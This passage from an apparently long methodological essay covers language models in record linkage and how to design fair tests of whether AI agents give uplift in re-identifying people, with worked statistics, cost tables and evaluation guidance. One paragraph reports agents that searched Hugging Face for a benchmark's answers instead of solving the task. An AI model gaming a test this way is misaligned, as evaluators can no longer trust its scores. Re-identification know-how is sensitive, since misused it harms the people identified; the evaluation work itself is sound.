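The pair in the opening section agreed on surname and birth year but not on postcode, and had a match probability of 0.30. If the model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, it answers yes for 95% of true matches and 10% of non-matches, so a yes multiplies the odds of a match by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. For this pair, a yes raises the odds from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 4.07, which is a probability of 4.07/5.07, or about 0.80.

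The same calculation for 100 such pairs looks like this:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches | 28.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Non-matches | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Match probability | 80% | 2% | 30% |

The model's answer acts as one more comparison field, with an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.10. A yes adds 3.2 bits to the pair's match weight, and a no subtracts 4.2.

If the office accepts links only above 0.85, a clerk must still review this pair when the model's answer is yes, but a no rules it out without review. Using the model would save clerks from reviewing about 64 of the 100 pairs, but one or two matches would be missed.

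Ather tested the method on 1,000 pairs of Canadian business records, half of them matches. Each non-match paired a business with the most similar record that staff had confirmed to be a different business. The language models were versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ran on the agency's computers so that no confidential data left the agency. On its own, the largest model had an F1 of 0.87, higher than that of either string comparator tested.

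Ather treats pairs with match probabilities between 0.35 and 0.85 as doubtful. The update reduced the share of doubtful pairs from 44.8% to 21.5%, which leaves 215 pairs for people to review instead of 448, a reduction of 52%.

The time saved is small for this number of pairs. On an ordinary processor, the largest model took about three hours for 1,000 pairs, or 11 seconds each. Abramitzky and colleagues' assistants needed about 13 seconds per link, though on a different task. A graphics processor cuts the model's time by about 70%, and a computer can run overnight without wages. But at the assistants' pace, reviewing 233 fewer pairs would save one person only about 50 minutes. With 100,000 doubtful pairs, the same proportional reduction would save about 190 hours.

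Pairs that leave the doubtful range may still be decided wrongly. An office that overestimated its model's accuracy would empty the range faster and make more mistakes. The experiment doesn't include clerks judging the same pairs, so it can't show whether the model does their work as well as they do. The string comparators are a weak baseline for business names, which are often hard to match because an abbreviation shares few letters with the full name.

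The models were probably much less accurate on the doubtful pairs than the model in the worked example. A single answer from a model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would have moved nearly every pair out of the doubtful range, but almost half stayed in it. Models have improved a great deal since Llama 3, so a repeat with a current model would probably move many more pairs out of the range.

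### When the model repeats the software's mistake

The update is valid only if, among true matches, the language model is equally likely to answer yes whatever the match score, and the same holds among non-matches. The Fellegi-Sunter model assumes the same kind of independence between its fields.

The assumption fails when the model and the software use the same evidence. Suppose two cousins share a surname and a birth year. The software gives their records a fairly high score because of this, and the model may label them a match for the same reason. The model's answer then repeats evidence the software has already counted.

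In the worked example, suppose the model wrongly answers yes for 40% of the non-matches that agree on surname and birth year, but for only 10% of all non-matches. For a pair that agrees on those fields, a yes then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and the true match probability is 0.50 rather than the 0.80 the office believes. If the model's answer depends only on which fields agree, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.30.

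Ather found signs of this problem. The language model's accuracy varied with the score, with more errors on pairs scored closest to 0.50.

An office has two fairly simple remedies. It can use doubtful pairs that clerks have labelled to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each band of scores, instead of taking an average that includes easy pairs. It can also give the model information that the score leaves out, such as a free-text job description or the names of other people in the household. Clerks can link the divorced man because they have this information, and a language model also has the most to add when it can use it.

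### When the answer key is wrong

All these estimates need labels, and the labels usually come from reviewers. If a system is better than the reviewers, the test counts some of its correct answers as errors.

Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 doubtful pairs and got 5% of them wrong. Suppose also that every system below except the last makes its mistakes independently of the reviewers.

| System | True error rate | Error rate against the labels |
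|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 5% |
| Better than the reviewers | 2% | 6.8% |
| Copies the reviewers, mistakes included | 5% | 0% |

The test ranks the worst system first. This could happen in practice because a model fine-tuned on reviewers' decisions can learn their habits as well as their skill.

The differences between matching methods can be small. In *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage*, Beheshti, Gondara and colleagues (2025) tested matchers on 52,917 pairs of patient records from Missouri's cancer registry, labelled by experienced staff. Probabilistic matching made 17 errors. Four fine-tuned generative models made between 6 and 11, and RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, made 27. Without fine-tuning, the best language model made 55 errors and the worst made 2,454.

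If the registry's staff had mislabelled one pair in 5,000, about 11 labels would be wrong, the same number that separates the best model from probabilistic matching. The fine-tuned models were also trained on 58,383 pairs from the following year, labelled in the same way. Their lead could mean that they link patients better or that they are better at predicting the staff's decisions.

An evaluator can distinguish these cases by blind re-adjudication, which means collecting every pair on which a system and the labels disagree and giving them to new reviewers without revealing which answer came from where. In the example above, the system that is better than the reviewers disagrees with the labels on 68 of the 1,000 pairs. The reviewers were wrong on 49 of these and the system on 19, so reviewing only these pairs again is enough to reverse the verdict.

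Bailey and colleagues used this method for the LIFE-M boys and called it a "police line-up". Two reviewers independently saw the hand link, the algorithm's link and other close candidates, and could accept or reject any of them. The reviewers reversed LIFE-M's decision in favour of an algorithm for less than 2% of the boys. Bailey and colleagues point out that the line-up can't catch a mistake that the hand linkers and the algorithm both made, because nobody reviews the cases where they agree. Adding a random sample of the agreed pairs would give an estimate of how common these shared mistakes are.

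New reviewers also need more information than the first ones had. Abramitzky and colleagues list 16 cases from Iowa in which an algorithm and a person chose different links. In one case, the record to be linked was for Paul Coulter, aged three and born in Kansas. The person chose a Paul Coater with the same birth year, and the algorithm chose a Paul Courter whose birth year differed by one. Nobody can tell from names and ages alone which choice was right. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", and the evaluator should report those pairs separately.

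In Missouri, the fine-tuned models and the probabilistic matcher disagreed with the labels on at most 78 pairs between them. A reviewer working at four or five pairs a minute could recheck them all in about 20 minutes.

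## How to design a fair comparison

The main comparisons between language models and older methods differ in almost everything that affects the size of the margin.

| Test | Evidence for the older method and the language model | Tuning of the older method | Guard against leakage | Pool, and share of targets with a match | People doing the same task | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix ratings, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* | The same traces and records | Two date tolerances | No web access | 1,000 users, 100% | None | None |
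| LinkedIn to Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues | 332 attributes; free-text summaries | Not described | Names and links removed | 89,000 accounts, 100% | None | None |
| Split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues | Names of forums; summaries of comments | Separate development set | One-year gap between halves | 10,000 accounts, 100% and lower shares | None | None |
| Names from the open web, Lermen and colleagues | No older method; free-text summaries | None | Names and links removed | Open web, about 100% | None | $1 to $4 per person |
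| Sanctions lists, Smith and colleagues | The same pairs of records | Threshold set on 2,000 pairs | None | Preselected pairs, 77% matches | None | Seconds per pair |
| Public benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues | The same pairs of records | Thresholds set on validation pairs | One model family | Preselected pairs, 9% to 42% matches | None | Computing time and memory |

Both methods worked from the same records in the Netflix, sanctions and public-benchmark tests, but not in the LinkedIn and Reddit ones. No study had people do the same task, and only the open-web study gave its cost in money. (The historical-census studies had the opposite gap, since they compared trained people with algorithms but included no language model.)

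### Records with known matches

One experiment could fill most of these gaps. It would use invented people, so that the evaluator knows the true matches and nobody is harmed if the agent finds them. The evaluator could create 100,000 people, each with two records that combine tidy fields with several pages of free text. A model from another developer should write the texts, because an agent might have an unfair advantage on texts that its own model wrote. The evaluator would also know how the errors in the tidy fields arose, and so could calculate the best score any method could reach on those fields, as with the Netflix traces.

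Invented texts may be unrealistic, so a second, smaller run should use real writing from perhaps 5,000 volunteers who have consented to the test. The volunteers need a separate pool because, if they were mixed with invented people, a system could narrow its search by spotting which texts were real.

Some targets should have no match in the pool, because precision can fall sharply when matches are rare. For example, the test could have 1,000 targets with a match and 1,000 without.

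### A ladder of baselines

Six methods then link the same records.

| Method | How it works here | What a gain over the row above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact join | Links records with equal values in chosen fields | |
| Fellegi-Sunter model | A specialist sets the comparisons, blocking and weights | Weighing partial agreement |
| Supervised matcher | Learns from labelled pairs | Learning from known matches |
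| Embedding search | Finds texts with similar meanings | Using the free text |
| Language-model pipeline | A model reads a shortlist in fixed steps | Reading candidates closely |
| Agent | The model chooses its own steps and tools | Choosing what to do next |

Scores won't always rise from one row to the next. For example, embedding search may well do worse than the Fellegi-Sunter model on tidy fields. The agent's gain in accuracy is its lead over the best older method.

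The Fellegi-Sunter model should have all its usual refinements, including the adjustment for rare values and several blocking passes. *FlexRL* (2026), which introduces a linkage package for R, notes that Bayesian versions of the model can build in the rule that each record has at most one match. The specialist should be free to use a Bayesian version.

A language model can supply the labels that the supervised matcher needs. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of setting up a conventional matcher. Matchers that data engineers configured by hand reached an average F1 of 89.4%, classifiers trained on human labels reached 91.6%, and the same classifiers trained on a language model's labels reached 93.7%. Some of the test sets had as few as 139 pairs, so it is uncertain which kind of label works better. But the result suggests that a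 language model can save most of the labour without doing any of the final matching. The evaluator should train the supervised matcher on both kinds of labels, but leave out the language model's labels when the baseline is meant to represent the tools available in 2021.

### Who extracts the details and who matches them

An agent that reads free text has two jobs. It works out which details matter, and it decides whether two sets of details belong to the same person. A crossed design combines each way of doing the first job with each way of doing the second. Suppose the methods reach these levels of recall at 90% precision:

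| Who extracts the fields | Match weights compare them | A language model compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 12% | 15% |
| Trained person | 40% | 46% |
| Language model | 38% | 45% |

A study that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would report a gain of 33 points. The other cells show that better extraction alone adds 26 points, better matching alone adds 3, and combining them adds another 4. Match weights also reach 40% when a trained person extracts the fields, so for most of the 33-point gain, the model's advantage is that it saves that person's reading time.

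The people who extract fields should follow the same instructions as the model and each see only one of the two files, since anyone who sees both may start matching records. The evaluator could also have the language model compare the raw texts, to measure how much information extraction loses.

A design with many cells can still be practical to run. The crossed study of matchers by Zhang and colleagues took a little over 850 GPU hours, or about 42 minutes per training run.

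### People with and without the agent

The experiment should also include people, because an attacker can combine an agent with ordinary software. Novices and specialists should link the files with Splink or similar software, and the evaluator should choose at random who also gets the agent. The evaluator should also run the agent alone, once with the software and once without it. If the agent does much better with the software, the evaluator should use that result to estimate what an attacker could do, and the result without the software to estimate how well the model itself weighs evidence.

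Some people in the group without the agent may use a language model anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this among the main threats to such trials, along with model updates during the study. Locked-down computers deal with unauthorized use. Model updates are harder to notice because some providers change the model behind an unchanged API address without telling anyone, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

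Small trials that compare people's work with and without an agent are hard to interpret. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. The agent saved them a statistically significant amount of time. But all five had co-written the study and knew when they had the agent, and there were no correct answers to check the reproductions against. A linkage trial with outside participants and known matches would avoid most of these weaknesses.

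The comparison would need a fairly large number of people, because the records that one person links are not independent. A single bad setting in Splink affects all of them. If recall varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison of two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points in average recall. Having each person work once with the agent and once without it, on different files and in random order, removes some of this variation. However, someone who has watched the agent set up Splink may do it better alone the next time.

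Reports should describe the people in any human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It calls on developers to describe how they recruited these people, how they got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the model's. It also calls on developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. Details about the people matter for linkage too, because a "specialist" could have ten years' experience or only a recent course.

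### Equal effort and sealed answers

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it, so baselines get less attention. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) reports that many clinical machine learning studies omit strong baselines or run them without basic adjustments. In linkage, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* runs fastLink and Splink mostly at default settings, although *EnsembleLink* notes that fastLink lets users adjust the thresholds by hand.

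Each method should have its own specialist who wants it to win, and all the specialists should get the same number of hours and the same development set. The size of the tuning data is a poor measure of effort. Smith and colleagues used 2,000 pairs to choose a single threshold for the sanctions matcher, while an automatic search used 200 pairs to try 15 candidate prompts for some of the language models. A log of the hours spent and every setting tried would be a better measure.

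An independent person should hold the answers to the test set and score each method once. The methods may read the test files, because anyone who links two files has both, and the expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates its weights from the files being linked. fuzzylink goes further and has a language model label pairs from those files. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* sensibly reports results for fuzzylink both as its developer designed it and with labels from separate data.

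Agents need closer monitoring than older software. In the leaderboard tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. They also found leaked test data in the instructions for one customer-service agent, but only after paying for the runs. The linkage test should run offline where possible, and someone should read the logs of a few trial runs before the main runs begin.

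### Letting every method abstain

Every method should be able to leave a target unmatched, because having this option can change which method performs best. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, EnsembleLink beat fastLink and Splink on nearly every benchmark when each method used a cut-off that required no labels. fastLink and Splink did better on the one exception, a voter file in which some people had no match.

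Telling agents not to guess can lower their scores. Kapoor and colleagues report that this happened to some models on a web-search benchmark because they withheld correct answers they had already found. It is better to have every method return its best candidate and a confidence score for each target. The evaluator can then use the development set to choose the threshold that gives 90% precision and apply it unchanged to the test set. The evaluator should also count refusals separately.

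### Counting money and specialist hours

A small gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra cost. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs, so the most expensive setting isn't always the most accurate.

The evaluator should separate the cost of setting up a method from the cost of each target. Suppose a specialist needs 24 hours at $100 an hour to set up Splink, after which each target costs almost nothing, while an agent needs one hour of a novice's time at $20 and then $2 per target.

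| Targets | Splink | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | $22 |
| 1,190 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 | $2,400 | $200,020 |

The agent costs far less than established methods for a stalker with one target, but far more for an organisation that wants to identify a whole population. A study that reported only an average cost per target would hide this difference. Studies should also report specialist hours separately from money, because a stalker may be unable to hire a specialist without revealing the plan.

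Plotting recall against cost shows which methods are worth using. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early argument for controlling cost in agent tests, notes that a user can mix two methods. Suppose one finds 40% of matches at $0.10 per target and another finds 60% at $2. A user who applies each to a random half of the targets would find about 50% of matches at an average of $1.05 per target. A new method that finds 48% at $1.50 is worse than this mixture, even though it finds more matches than the cheaper method.

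Reported costs should include failed runs, labelling, and time spent checking false matches. Repeated runs are affordable, since Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 task attempts, or less than $2 each.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Each method tries the same 1,000 matchable targets, so the analysis should compare them target by target.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
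|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 560 | 60 |
| Agent wrong | 40 | 340 |

The agent finds 620 of 1,000 people and the baseline finds 600, a gain of 2 percentage points. The 900 people whom both methods find or both miss don't help show which method is better. Of the other 100, the agent alone finds 60 and the baseline alone finds 40, a difference of 20. If the methods were equally good, these 100 would split about evenly, and the difference would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so z = 20/10 = 2.0. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 4 points.

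Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of people would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 1.0, and a z of only 0.9. Researchers should publish the counts of 60 and 40, because readers can't work them out from the scores of 62% and 60%. If the counts were 260 and 240, the gain would still be 2 points, but z would be 0.9.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims in trials with people, which requires a z of about 2.8. Meeting that level would take nearly 2,000 matchable targets at the same rates of disagreement.

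### Why one run of an agent is not enough

The calculation above treats the agent's answers as fixed, but a second run would give different ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained even when the models were set to always choose the most probable next word.

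An agent's score depends partly on luck in its answers to individual questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the luck of which questions a test contains. A paired comparison of single runs already includes both kinds, provided that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Wang finds that the luck in the answers is usually larger when comparing models, so averaging several runs can make a test much more sensitive.

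A linkage agent's mistakes may not be independent across targets, because an agent that writes one program for all 1,000 targets can get many of them wrong through a single bad choice. The 19-point spread in Claude 4.5's results on two-film Netflix traces fits this explanation. Independent mistakes would produce a spread of only about 5 points with 100 targets per sample, and a smaller one with more targets. A single run isn't enough to measure the variation that shared mistakes cause, however many targets it includes.

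Suppose shared choices make the agent's score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the average gain is still 2 points. For simplicity, the rest of the standard error stays at 1 point.

| Agent runs | Standard error of the gain | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 points | 1.1 |
| 5 | √(1² + 1.5²/5) = 1.2 points | 1.7 |
| 20 | √(1² + 1.5²/20) = 1.05 points | 1.9 |

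An agent's results vary between runs, so a z statistic of 2.0 from one run can be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a significance test comparing one run of each method, which correctly described those two runs but couldn't show that the methods differed. Results from the established method also vary, because two specialists will set up Splink differently. At least three specialists should therefore set it up independently.

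An attacker can also run an agent several times. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and 16% in all five. The 53% would overstate the danger in linkage because an attacker who gets five different names from the agent may have no way to tell which is right, whereas a programmer can run tests to see which attempt worked.

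### Which baseline answers which question

Comparing agents with a tuned baseline could understate how much they help attackers, because few attackers have a specialist who will spend a week on Splink. The evaluator can address this by recording each method's recall at 90% precision as the tuning proceeds.

| Hours of tuning | Splink | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 58% | 38 points |
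| 8 | 52% | 62% | 10 points |
| 40 | 62% | 64% | 2 points |

All three leads are correct, but the first is relevant to someone with a free evening and the last to an intelligence agency. Both the right baseline and the result that would count as uplift depend on the policy question. The margins below are examples, and evaluators should set their own before the test.

| Policy question | Baseline | Result that would count |
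|---|---|---|
| Could a skilled organisation identify more people? | Best older method after 40 hours of tuning, with the same evidence | Uplift in accuracy: at least 5 points more recall at 90% precision, with an interval that excludes zero |
| Can anyone now link free text that nobody could link before? | Trained people extract the fields without a time limit, and the best older method matches them | Uplift in reach: the same 5 points |
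| Could an unskilled person now do a specialist's work? | Novices with the internet and free linkage software, and a specialist for comparison | Uplift in labour: novices with the agent come within 2 points of the specialist at a tenth of the cost, and novices without it don't |
| Is risk growing with each new model? | The tools of a fixed year, such as 2021 | Any of the above, measured from that year |
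| Does removing names still protect a dataset? | None, because total risk matters here | Not a question of uplift: the cheapest method, agents included, identifies more people than the publisher can accept |

By these standards, the 2-point gain in the statistical example would not count as uplift in accuracy. In the crossed design, the language model that does both jobs beats the trained person with match weights, 45% to 40%. That 5-point gain would just meet the standard for reach if the interval excluded zero, but it is much smaller than the 33-point gain the simplest comparison would have shown.

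### Could a strict test delay a warning?

Recruiting specialists and novices takes months, and developers may release a new model in the meantime. This is a serious problem, but mainly for the trials with people. The exact join, the Fellegi-Sunter model and the supervised matcher don't change when a new model is released, so the evaluator can run them once and store the results. Comparing a new agent, working without people, with those results would take days. The evaluator would need several sealed test sets, because developers learn a little about a set each time they see a score from it.

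A large lead in the quick test should be enough for a provisional warning. If an agent finds 60% of targets at 90% precision and the stored baselines find 20%, a developer can restrict the model while the human trial continues. The trial may later show that people with Splink do nearly as well, in which case the restriction will have blocked some legitimate use for a few months. But nobody can undo identifications made while the developer waits for the trial to finish.

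Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because decisions about AI systems seldom depend on a single yes or no, and a detailed description of how people use a model is more useful. This is reasonable for small laboratory trials, and notes on how novices use an agent would be valuable here too. The argument is less convincing for the automatic methods, where adding another 1,000 invented targets is easy.

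McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in and which would rule it out. For ruling it out, the upper end of the interval matters most. An interval from 0 to 4 points rules out a 10-point gain in accuracy, even though it barely establishes any gain. An interval from −5 to 25 points is inconclusive because it includes both a loss and a large gain, so reporting it as "no significant uplift" would give false reassurance.
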